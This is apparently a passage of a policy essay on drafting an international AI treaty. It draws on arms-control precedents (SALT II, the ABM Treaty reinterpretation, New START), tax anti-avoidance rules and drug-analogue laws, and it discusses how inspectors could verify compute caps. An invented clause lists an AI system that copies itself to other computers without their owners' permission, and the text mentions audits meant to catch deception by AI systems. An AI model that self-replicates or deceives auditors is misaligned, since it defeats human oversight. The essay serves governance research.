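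How much these duties help depends on which words are in dispute. "Training run" is an open term, so a government could argue that the purpose of a compute cap requires counting two closely linked runs as one. But 10^24 has only one ordinary meaning, and nobody can interpret it as 10^23, even if training methods have improved. Good faith does not create a lower limit either. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice held that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist.

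An early ban on poison gas had the same weakness. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the rule in force before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which was technically allowed but plainly defeated the purpose of the ban.

### SALT II and "any other manner"

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their long-range missile launchers and bombers. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (State Department, 1979) commits each side not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The two governments attached pages of agreed statements to some other articles, but none to Article XII.

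The vague wording was a compromise. Soviet negotiators had wanted an explicit ban on giving strategic weapons technology to other countries, mainly to keep NATO allies from getting American cruise missiles. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still had separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. In April 1978 the Soviet side tentatively offered to drop the transfer ban in return for a general clause.

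The two governments then read the clause differently. The United States told its allies that the clause only made explicit a duty every treaty party already has, and that existing cooperation would continue. If that was right, Article XII added almost nothing to the duty of good faith. The Soviet side reportedly held that any transfer would be circumvention. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* dates the first public signs of European concern to December 1977, well before the signing. No court ever considered which reading was correct. The treaty never took legal effect, although the Federation of American Scientists records that both governments made political pledges to observe it.

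The negotiators had a clearer model in Article IX of the ABM Treaty, which bans transfers outright. An agreed statement extends the ban to blueprints. But the American delegation stated for the record in 1972 that the ban set no precedent for a treaty on offensive weapons.

SALT II deals with future technology better in its definitions. One definition covers missiles with several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. It describes the aiming mechanisms of the time and adds "other devices which may be developed in the future", so it covered a new mechanism as soon as somebody built it.

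Another definition is an equivalent-capability clause. It lists the heavy bombers of 1979 and adds any future type that could do the same job "in a manner similar or superior". The parties were to agree on the criteria later in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint forum set up under the earlier agreements. An aircraft that would otherwise count could be exempt if it had differences, verifiable by satellite, showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union was to alter 31 tanker aircraft to meet this test. An AI treaty would have trouble copying the test, because inspectors cannot tell what a model can do from the outside of a data centre.

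Even for aircraft, the two governments found it hard to agree on what counted as equivalent. They argued for years about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was a heavy bomber. They eventually left it off the list, and the Soviet leader gave separate assurances about its range and production.

### The ABM Treaty's provisions on future technology

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, because each side feared that a national shield would push the other to build more missiles. It allowed each country two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. Four provisions deal with types of weapon, the first three in Fredsakademiet's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, a Danish website's copy of the text:

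- Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article III forbids the deployment of ABM systems or their components, apart from the permitted sites.
- Article V forbids the development, testing or deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Agreed Statement D concerns future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. It makes specific limits on them "subject to discussion" in the commission and to agreement under the amendment article.

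The wording of Statement D comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D leaves open what the parties may do before they agree on limits. The later dispute produced two main readings, which newspapers called narrow and broad.

| Activity with a laser or other new kind of ABM system | Restrictive ("narrow") reading | Permissive ("broad") reading |
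|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing it at a fixed site on land | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed |
| Developing and testing it in space, in the air, at sea or on a mobile launcher | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deploying it anywhere | Forbidden until the parties amend the treaty | Forbidden until the parties amend the treaty |

When the State Department (1972) sent the ABM Treaty to President Nixon, it explained that Article II defines an ABM system by its function, and that the treaty would not permit the deployment of a new kind of system. Its summary was less clear about development and testing. The department listed development, testing and deployment as forbidden for systems in space or on mobile launchers, but only deployment as forbidden for systems with new types of component. It did not expressly say which rule applied to a laser in space.

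### How the clause came to permit what it was meant to restrict

In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which included work on weapons in space. Under the restrictive reading, the United States could not test such weapons there. On October 6, 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment.

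The legal argument for this was roughly that Article II lists interceptors, launchers and radars, so "ABM system" means the technology of 1972, and the ban in Article V, which uses the same term, covers only that technology. The argument also held that the negotiators would not have needed to deal with other physical principles separately, in Statement D, if the articles already covered them. Finally, Statement D provides for new systems being "created", which has to involve developing and testing them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* made the inference briefly, saying that the negotiators had anticipated such development and "thus" it was permitted.

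The word "currently" in Article II counts against this argument, because it suggests that the list was only an example. Statement D also begins with its stated purpose, which is to ensure that the parties keep their duty not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. That purpose makes little sense unless the duty already covers the new systems.

The permissive reading also goes too far, because if lasers fall outside Article II, then Article III does not forbid their deployment either, and only Statement D restricts it. Statement D can be read as requiring only a discussion, which is how NTI summarises it. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* describes an even broader interpretation that would have allowed deployment.

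Still, the permissive reading had some support in the negotiating record. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, sent him a secret memorandum setting out both readings. Nitze wrote in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the American negotiators had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet side had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. If the Soviet Union had never agreed to stop developing such systems, an American lawyer could reasonably ask why the United States should, even though its own negotiators had sought the stricter rule and failed to get a clear one.

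Nitze advised against changing position. The planned research, which would cost $26 billion over five years, was compatible with the restrictive reading. A literal approach could also help the Soviet Union, which had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Another agreed statement banned such radars except for tracking objects in space, which Soviet officials said was this radar's purpose. The American complaint depended on reading the exception in light of the whole treaty, the method that the new interpretation of Statement D rejected.

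### The reply and the outcome

The Soviet government said that the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty. Several NATO allies also objected. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz promised to keep to the restrictive reading in practice but insisted that the permissive one was fully justified. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* links the disagreement to the failed Reykjavik summit a year later, where the Soviets wanted to confine SDI to laboratories.

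The US Senate had approved the treaty in 1972, and some senators believed they had approved the restrictive reading. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Sam Nunn, William Cohen and others spent months getting the negotiating records from a reluctant administration. In 1987 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, published a study defending the permissive reading. Nunn concluded the opposite, relying heavily on what officials had told the Senate before it voted. Both countries had also kept to the restrictive reading for 15 years.

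The Senate committee's minority staff sided with Sofaer in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which has the same title as Nitze's memorandum. It listed the text, the negotiating record, the ratification record and the parties' later practice as sources of a treaty's meaning. The first two were open to argument, but the last two favoured Nunn and probably deserved more weight, because both governments had long planned their programmes around the same understanding.

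No court settled the dispute. Congress used its control of the budget to keep tests within the restrictive reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty.

In 1997 the United States and Russia tried to distinguish ABM systems more clearly from defences against shorter-range missiles. In their joint statement, published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), they promised not to develop, test or deploy space-based components for these defences that used other physical principles and could replace interceptors. The agreement that followed, in NTI's copy, says the aim was to avoid ambiguity. But the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that each country still had to judge for itself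 whether systems with interceptors faster than 3 kilometres a second complied. The new agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

The restrictive reading lasted as long as it did largely because of institutions inside one of the two countries. Some parties to an AI treaty might lack such institutions. A government with no independent legislature could adopt a convenient new reading without having to hand over its records or defend its budget.

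### New START's consultation route

Article V of New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a party that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The party did not have to wait until the other side had deployed the weapon, or prove that the treaty covered it.

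But the commission could act only by agreement, and the article did not require the other country to stop work in the meantime. The US Senate also recorded its understanding that future long-range non-nuclear weapons outside the treaty's definitions would not count as new kinds of arms.

In 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that did not fit the treaty's existing categories, and the parties never brought either under its limits. The commission last met in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

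### Default, decision and record

The effect of a duty to consult depends heavily on what applies while the parties disagree. Either side can keep a new method forbidden if it is banned until both approve it, or keep it allowed if it is permitted until both agree to restrict it.

| Provision | Position before the parties agree | Who can change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, new ways of aiming warheads | Covered | The parties, by amendment |
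| SALT II, future heavy bombers | Covered if "similar or superior", on criteria still to be agreed | The parties, through their commission |
| ABM Treaty, new physical principles | Disputed for development and testing | The parties, by amendment |
| New START, new kinds of arms | Allowed unless an existing definition covers them | The parties, after discussion in their commission |
| MIRI's November 2025 text, unlisted training methods above 10^22 FLOP | Forbidden | The treaty's own bodies, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

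The invented clause below is for an AI treaty that has a compute cap and a list of approved training methods.

> The limits in this treaty apply to every method of training, including methods unknown when the parties signed it. No party shall allow a run above 10^22 FLOP that uses an unlisted method until the technical body has approved the method in writing. If the body does not decide, the method remains forbidden. Nothing in this article permits an activity that another article forbids.

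Paragraph 3 is meant to prevent a repeat of the 1985 inference. Without it, a government could argue that the procedure for new methods replaces the treaty's other restrictions on them. Paragraph 2 provides a default and a body with power to decide, both of which Statement D lacked. The drawback is that a rival with a veto could block a harmless method just to hold back a competitor.

The clause also needs a record of what its negotiators meant. The ABM Treaty negotiators did this well for mobile launchers. The American delegation said in 1971 that a ban on mobile systems would rule out launchers and radars that were not permanent and fixed, and later asked whether the Soviets agreed. In April 1972 the Soviet delegation confirmed that the two sides had a general common understanding on this point. The published statements contain no similar exchange about lasers in space.

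AI negotiators could agree on how the treaty would apply to a dozen hypothetical cases, such as a new training method that needs a tenth of the computation, and attach their answers to the treaty. They should give legislatures the same answers before any vote. Explanations from only one side are worth less. In 1972, for example, the American delegation listed events that it would treat as testing a weapon "in an ABM mode", but recorded the list only as a unilateral statement.

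### Cases A and B between two rivals

Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so if the developer worked in one of them and the other complained, the complaining state could not force a ruling.

In Case A, an efficient model trained under the cap matches an older one trained far above it. The rival has a weak argument if it relies on good faith alone, because the cap is a number and the developer stayed under it. A promise not to circumvent the treaty "in any other manner" helps a little, but the host state can reply that using less computation is what the cap requires. That reply would be stronger if the drafters had copied the articles in SALT II and the ABM Treaty that expressly allow modernisation.

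Under the invented clause, the rival would have a stronger complaint if the saving came from an unlisted method, because the host state would have needed approval before the run. Going ahead without it would be a breach whatever the model could do. If the saving came from better data, it would be unclear, as under MIRI's whitelist, whether new data counts as a new method.

The rival has a stronger argument in Case B, where two models that are each under the cap operate as one system. It can say that, given the purpose of the cap, "training run" includes both. Under MIRI's draft, the host state could answer with an inference like the one from 1985. It would reason that because the drafters expressly banned splitting chip clusters in one article but wrote no such rule for training runs in another, they must have meant to allow split runs. A sentence stating that the chip rule implies nothing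 about training runs would block this argument, and a rule that linked runs be counted together would make it irrelevant.

If the host state trains one model and an ally outside the treaty trains the other, SALT II's words "through any other state" closely fit the case. The host state could still call the arrangement ordinary cooperation, as the United States did with its NATO allies. A transfer ban modelled on the ABM Treaty would be harder to evade, provided it covered model weights and training code as well as chips.

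In either case, the rival would take its complaint to a joint commission. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the ABM Treaty's commission could not impose sanctions. But according to Fredsakademiet, whenever the United States raised a concern there in the early years, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or provided information that eased the concern. Under an AI treaty, stopping the activity would be a weaker remedy if the model had already been built.

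If talks fail, the rival can respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and they regard fear of such a response as the main reason states comply. Under an AI treaty, responding in kind would create a second system of the kind the cap was supposed to prevent. The rival could instead withdraw, which under SALT II and the ABM Treaty required six months' notice. At the speed MIRI estimates, 64 H100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in six months.

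## What vagueness costs and how drafters contain it

In extreme cases, vague wording leads a state to withdraw from a treaty over a disputed clause, but it causes smaller problems much earlier. Suppose a treaty bans "highly dangerous" AI systems without explaining the phrase, as Miotti and Wasil's text nearly does. A developer planning a new model could not tell whether the model would be lawful, and its lawyers could only list the arguments on each side.

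Under a vague clause, some developers will give up harmless work, especially if the penalty is severe. Enforcement also becomes selective, because officials who could plausibly accuse almost any large developer have to choose whom to pursue. They may choose a rival country's companies or a firm with few friends in government.

Finally, governments accuse one another and nobody can settle who is right. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, neither side has to accept a ruling. A measure that reduces one of these problems may not reduce the others. A binding court would settle these disputes, for example, but developers would still have to guess what the clause covered until the court ruled.

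### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Vague wording also saves money in drafting, because drafters don't have to answer every question in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of precise rules and vaguer standards. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers must work out its content before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because people have to predict what it will mean and a judge later has to decide. A rule is therefore better value when the same question comes up often.

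Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, d the extra cost of applying the standard to one case, and n the number of cases that arise while the rule is still usable. The rule is cheaper if

n x d > F.

With invented figures of $10 million for F and $500,000 for d, the rule pays for itself after 20 cases. A treaty body that saw five unusual training arrangements a year would take four years to reach 20. If r stayed at 10, a definition based on the computation a given ability takes would by then be wrong by a factor of 10,000. A standard is therefore the better choice for conduct that is this rare and changes this quickly.

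But Kaplow also counts the costs people bear in deciding how to act. If 200 ordinary developers a year had to pay for advice on whether the standard covered them, the savings from using the rule instead would cover its cost in about five weeks. A catch-all clause is therefore cheap only if most developers can safely ignore it without paying for advice.

People are more likely to comply with a rule they can look up than with a standard whose meaning a judge decides after they have acted. A late ruling does limited harm in a dispute about money, but it may be useless once someone has copied a dangerous model.

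Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers settle its content. A compute cap fits the danger poorly, partly because it is a single number. A rule with a dozen conditions could fit better and still be fixed in advance. However, someone would have to research every condition, and each would give developers something else to design around.

### The rule-of-law objection

A law should let people know what it requires of them. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*, accept that general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) breach this principle. Every law has some doubtful cases, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called its penumbra, as distinct from the core where it clearly applies. Prebble and Prebble say that GAARs are arguably "nothing but penumbras", because legislators adopt them for schemes they cannot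 foresee.

Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong. John Rawls argued that people who are unsure of their legal rights do not know how free they are. Friedrich Hayek thought that people who know the law in advance can choose whether to become subject to it. A taxpayer surprised by a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) did not have that choice. On Joseph Raz's account, it offends people's dignity to encourage them to plan through detailed tax rules and then frustrate their plans with a general one.

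A law can be too vague for the authorities to use. In 1935 the Senate of Danzig, aligning its criminal law with Nazi Germany's, made it a crime to do anything that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". Prebble and Prebble report that this rule led to very few prosecutions in Danzig or Germany, because even the compliant judges of the time could make little sense of it.

Their case for keeping GAARs begins with how hard people try to avoid tax and how many openings detailed rules give them. In a British case that the House of Lords decided in 1988, the Bowater group wanted to sell land for more than £250,000 when a special tax applied to development gains above £50,000. It sold a fifth of the land to each of five sister companies for £36,000. Each company then sold its share to the buyer for £52,000, making a gain of only £16,000, so the group escaped the tax. In a book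 version of the article, Prebble and Prebble add that the result would probably have been different in New Zealand, which has a GAAR. An AI developer could divide a training run in much the same way.

Tax avoidance schemes leave people in the same economic position paying different amounts of tax, and attract investment into projects with no other merit. General anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) may therefore be the lesser evil, even though they breach the rule of law. The people affected nearly always know that they are planning aggressively. Tax professionals complain that GAARs also frighten businesses away from legitimate plans, but when one of the Prebbles asked for examples at professional meetings, nobody offered any.

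That silence is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to publicise a plan it abandoned, and Cowx and Kerr's figures suggest that GAARs do discourage some foreign investment. Prebble and Prebble also acknowledge Hayek's likely reply that the rule of law is valuable because societies keep to it even when a breach looks useful. In any case, the defence carries over poorly to an AI treaty. Prebble and Prebble consider certainty extremely important where a law imposes criminal penalties, and less so where the authorities cancel a tax advantage. A treaty that could send people to prison, or lead to the military strikes that MIRI's draft allows, needs much more certainty than a GAAR provides.

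### Similar drugs and psychoactive drugs

When a government bans drugs by listing them, chemists slightly alter a banned molecule and shops sell the new version until the government bans that too. The United States responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act, which covers drugs that resemble banned ones. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead defines drugs by their effect.

The American statute treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The text joins these conditions with "or", but the government accepted in *McFadden v. United States* that it had to prove both the similar structure and the actual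 or claimed effect. The Act does not specify how much similarity is substantial. A defence lawyers' brief in that case, NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), complained that appeals courts applied several markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had no agreed test.

Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video shop with "bath salts", stimulant powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, he borrowed language from the Act for his labels. Some labels said the powder was not for human consumption, and others said it contained none of certain listed drugs or their analogues. The jury convicted him on nine counts without having to decide whether he knew that the law controlled his products.

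The Supreme Court held in June 2015 that this was not enough. Prosecutors had to show that McFadden knew the powders were controlled, even if he could not identify them, or that he knew the features that made them analogues, even if he had never heard of the Act. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that convictions might become harder to obtain. The Court also rejected his vagueness argument, partly because a knowledge requirement narrows a prohibition and limits prosecutors' discretion.

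The requirement protects a seller who is mistaken about what is in the packet. It probably does less for a chemist who knows the structure and effect perfectly well but misjudges whether a jury will call them "substantially similar". Chief Justice Roberts thought that even knowing a drug's name should not always be enough. To make the point, he asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

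Britain's Act bans the supply of any substance that alters mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Since that would include coffee and beer, the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, as well as activities such as health care and research. The ban is much broader than the American one, but most shopkeepers would find it easier to apply because it doesn't require them to compare one substance with another.

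The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Police forces reported after six months that 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs, 31 shops had closed and officers had made 492 arrests. By the time of the review there had been about 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. It did not change significantly among children under 16, and it continued or rose in prisons.

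New substances also kept appearing, although the review based this on few samples. The Home Office suggested that suppliers might still be trying to avoid the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which has heavier penalties, or designing drugs to get around other countries' laws. Street dealers became the main source, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reported higher prices and stronger drugs.

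The Home Office concluded that the Act had met most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) described the same review as an admission of extensive failure. The figures cannot prove what the Act caused, because the ban covered the whole country at once and some of the drugs soon came under the older law. But they suggest that a broad ban works best on sellers whose business depends on being legal. A catch-all clause in an AI treaty would likewise have the most effect on companies that wanted to stay within the law.

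Defining drugs by effect does not remove the need for lists either. A prosecution requires a laboratory to match the substance to a reference sample, and a new compound needs its own tests to show that it is psychoactive.

### Containment devices

A safe harbour is a range of conduct that a catch-all clause cannot cover. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, already exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP from oversight. If a catch-all clause also exempted runs below that figure, most students and small companies would never need a lawyer. But anything dangerous inside the harbour would be lawful, and like a fixed cap, the harbour would permit more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Drafters can withhold the protection from anyone who hides a run or has a forbidden purpose, but then developers have to worry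 about what counts as hiding.

Advance rulings help developers whose plans fall outside the safe harbour. A company describes its plan and gets a binding answer before it trains anything, so the treaty body needs to work out the standard only for cases that arise. Rulings take staff and time. If 200 developers a year applied, and three reviewers each spent ten working days on every application, the body would need about 27 full-time reviewers. Developers would also have to reveal trade secrets, and reviewers would tend to refuse doubtful plans, since they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a useful model that nobody built. MIRI's rule guards against inaction by treating 30 days of silence as approval, but the agency can extend the period without limit, subject to appeal.

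An expert panel makes selective enforcement less likely, because the officials who bring a case no longer decide what the clause means. Britain uses such a panel for abusive tax schemes. Finding independent members would be harder in AI, where many of the best-qualified people work for the companies concerned or hope to. Governments can also reject the advice of a panel that is only advisory. In December 2016 Britain's drug advisers recommended temporary controls on etizolam, a sedative, and several other drugs, and the minister refused. Making the panel's decisions binding would avoid that, but governments may not agree to it on a matter of national security.

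A knowledge requirement protects people who break the law by mistake, although McFadden's case shows that it doesn't make the law any clearer. It also rewards developers for not testing what their models can do. Drafters can reduce this problem by counting deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and by requiring knowledge only for punishment, so that officials can still stop a developer who didn't know. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty offers another partial remedy: national agencies would keep in touch with researchers near restricted fields and tell them what is off limits, so fewer of them could plead ignorance.

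Examples, such as hypothetical cases attached to the treaty, are easy to add, and they work best in pairs, with one case that the clause just covers and one that it just misses. However, officials can write good examples only of tricks they already know. Lawyers may also argue that anything unlike the examples is allowed, as the American government did in 1985 when it interpreted the ABM Treaty's list of components. Stating that the examples are not exhaustive weakens that argument, though the word "currently" in the ABM Treaty did not prevent it.

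With a narrow list of permitted uses, the clause can be broad and still leave most people in no doubt. The Home Office found no known evidence that Britain's drug ban had harmed exempt trades or activities, and by 2018 the government had not needed to amend the list. Some sellers argued that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicine, and the Court of Appeal held that courts must decide this product by product. Canisters that were not made for medical use and were supplied purely for recreation did not qualify. An AI treaty that exempted "medical technology" could lead to similar arguments. The larger drawback is that a list written today leaves out good uses that nobody has thought of yet, and their inventors would have to wait for an amendment.

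An expiry date makes governments reconsider a clause instead of letting a poor one stay in force by default. Temporary drug orders in Britain last 12 months, during which advisers gather evidence for a permanent decision. But a state that dislikes a clause can delay its renewal, and a developer can wait for it to lapse. Expiry is safer for a single decision, such as classifying one training method, than for the general prohibition that supports all the others.

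### A precise limit that changes quickly

Drafters could instead avoid vague wording by keeping an exact cap and letting an agency lower it quickly. Both MIRI versions give the Director-General an emergency power to do so. If the cap effectively loosens by a factor of r each year and the agency corrects it every L years, it loosens by a factor of r^L between corrections. At r = 10, that is a factor of 10 with yearly corrections, 1.8 with quarterly ones and 1.2 with monthly ones.

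The agency would not need to agree on r first. Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let it require tests of lawfully trained models and use the results to decide whether to revise the limits. If models trained just under the cap began to score above a chosen reference, the agency would lower the cap. Capability tests are better suited to adjusting a cap than to determining which models are banned. An error of a few points would make the next cap slightly too high or too low for everyone, but it would not make one company's finished model illegal.

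| Problem | Cap revised every month | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradually becomes more efficient | Keeps up, and everyone knows the current figure | Requires a judgement about each model |
| One new method suddenly cuts the computation needed | Changes only after somebody has used the method | Can cover the first model, if officials recognise it in time |
| A developer splits one run into two | Makes the developer use smaller parts, or more of them | Can treat the parts as one run |
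| A small model is built to attack computer networks | Would have to fall so low that it stopped ordinary work | Can forbid the purpose |

Revising a cap quickly works better than a catch-all clause when the cap loses its effect gradually, the agency can see this happening and governments trust the agency to set the number. It also gives governments less to argue about, because a training run is either over the current figure or not. It works less well against sudden jumps, deliberate evasion and small specialised systems.

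Frequent changes also create uncertainty. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Prebble and Prebble discuss, counted reasonable stability among the conditions law must meet to work at all. At r = 10, a four-month training run would begin under one cap and finish under another less than half as high. The agency could let the run finish under the old cap, but developers would then rush to start large runs whenever they expected a cut.

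A treaty can use both a catch-all clause and a precise list, as British drug law has. The minister rejected the temporary order on etizolam because it would have removed the offence of possessing the drug in prison. The general ban covered etizolam's supply for the next six months, until the government moved the drug to the permanent list in June 2017. A catch-all clause used this way only has to work until the precise rule is ready, so its vagueness matters for less time.

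### Rewriting "highly dangerous"

Article II of Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires governments to prohibit "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems". The invented clause below is an attempt to make those words usable.

> 1. No party shall allow anyone to develop, keep, transfer or use a listed system. Models that run together count as one system.
>
> 2. The expert panel shall list a system if tests in the annex show that, alone or with a user who has no specialist training, it can:
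>
> (a) produce a biological or chemical weapon able to kill 1,000 people;
>
> (b) shut down a country's electricity or water supply for a day; or
>
> (c) copy itself to other computers without their owners' permission and keep running there.
>
> 3. A developer may ask the panel before training whether it expects to list a planned system. If the panel answers no, having been given full and accurate facts, that answer protects the developer from punishment, but the panel may still list the system later.
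>
> 4. No one shall be punished for developing a system before its listing unless they expected it to meet paragraph 2 or deliberately avoided finding out.
>
> 5. The panel shall revise the annex every 12 months. The existing tests apply until new ones take effect.

The clause replaces "highly dangerous" with three harms and specifies who decides. It also covers keeping and transferring a system, which the original wording omits. The panel can list an unfinished model if a checkpoint passes the tests, and it can test the pair of models in Case B together. A developer still cannot know the result for certain before training, but it knows what the panel will test for and has some protection if it asks first.

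The tighter wording of paragraph 2 leaves out a good deal. It doesn't cover a system that helps an experienced virologist work ten times faster but is no use to a beginner. It also leaves out systems that manipulate voters, systems that speed up research towards superintelligence, and a system whose deadliest weapon would kill 900 people. The efficient model in Case A is lawful unless it can do one of the three listed things, even though it matches a model trained with ten times the permitted computation. The original phrase could arguably have covered all of these.

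The worst omission is a danger that nobody has imagined, which "other forms" was presumably meant to cover. Adding "(d) cause any harm of similar gravity" would cover it, but would also bring back the kind of argument that American courts have had about "substantially similar" drugs. A drafter could limit the consequences of that argument by letting (d) justify only a 90-day pause for testing. If the panel still did not know how to test for the new danger after 90 days, the developer could resume.

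## How a breach would be detected and proved

An expert panel can list a dangerous system only if it knows the system exists and can get access to it. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap can start by looking for chips, but most of the evidence that someone has breached a catch-all clause is inside a model, in a company's files or in somebody's head.

### What inspectors would have to observe

| Clause | Main evidence | Can outsiders observe it? |
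|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips, electricity use, cooling equipment and logs of what the chips did | Partly, if the site is large |
| Equivalent-capability clause | The model's test results, with tools and further training | No, testers need the model |
| Purpose criterion | Plans, budgets, training data and staff messages | No |
| Anti-circumvention clause | The compute records, links between runs and the reasons for them | Only the chips |

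In Case A, inspectors could check every chip and log and find nothing wrong, because the developer used only 6 x 10^23 FLOP. They would have to test the model to learn that it is as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP. In Case B, the developer reported both runs. Inspectors might discover from network traffic that the two models now work as one system, but they would need messages, budgets or an engineer's testimony to learn why the developer trained them separately.

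A compute cap is not easy to verify either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that analysts with satellite images can find most data centres of at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody has tried to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The coolers at a 1,000-chip site look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. A run at the cap could therefore take place in a building that satellite analysts would not notice.

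Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a fuller search would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Research into efficient training leaves even less evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by his MIRI colleague Barnett that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

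### Which proposed measures would help

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them partly by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites without permission, but its inspectors can enter a foreign data centre only if the host country lets them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into subgoals, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear sites. Harack and colleagues published an Oxford report on verification that same year.

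Koopmanschap and Barten compared these three proposals with five others. Every category in their comparison concerns chips, the work that chips do, or the people who make, use or know about chips, and none tests what a finished model can do. This is partly because they studied only agreements that work by controlling hardware, but it means the best-developed measures mostly support the cap. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify a research ban is more useful for a catch-all clause.

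| Measure | Proposed by | What it could add to a catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Wasil, Baker, Harack and their colleagues | Very little, since lawful and unlawful models can come from the same building |
| Rerunning declared training | Baker and colleagues | Evidence that the declared code and data really produced the model |
| Whistleblower protection | Wasil, Baker, Harack and their colleagues | Direct evidence of a purpose or of a plan to evade the cap |
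| Challenge inspections | Wasil, Baker, Harack and their colleagues | Access to records or models at a suspected site |
| Registering research plans in advance | Scher | A declared purpose to compare with later conduct |
| Keeping records for inspectors | Scher | Reasons for a decision, written before any dispute |
| Testing models for unexplained gains | Scher | A lead to follow up, though not proof |

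Registration would probably help a purpose criterion most. Scher points out that if a registered organisation does banned research, either officials misclassified its plan or it bypassed the register, which is a flagrant violation in itself. Inspectors can then argue about what a team did rather than what it intended. Registration works less well for research whose results surprise even the people who registered it.

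Some of the technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive, and it does not allow continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of AI audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. In Case B, such a record might reveal two models in separate clusters exchanging text, but it would miss the exchange if both ran in the same cluster.

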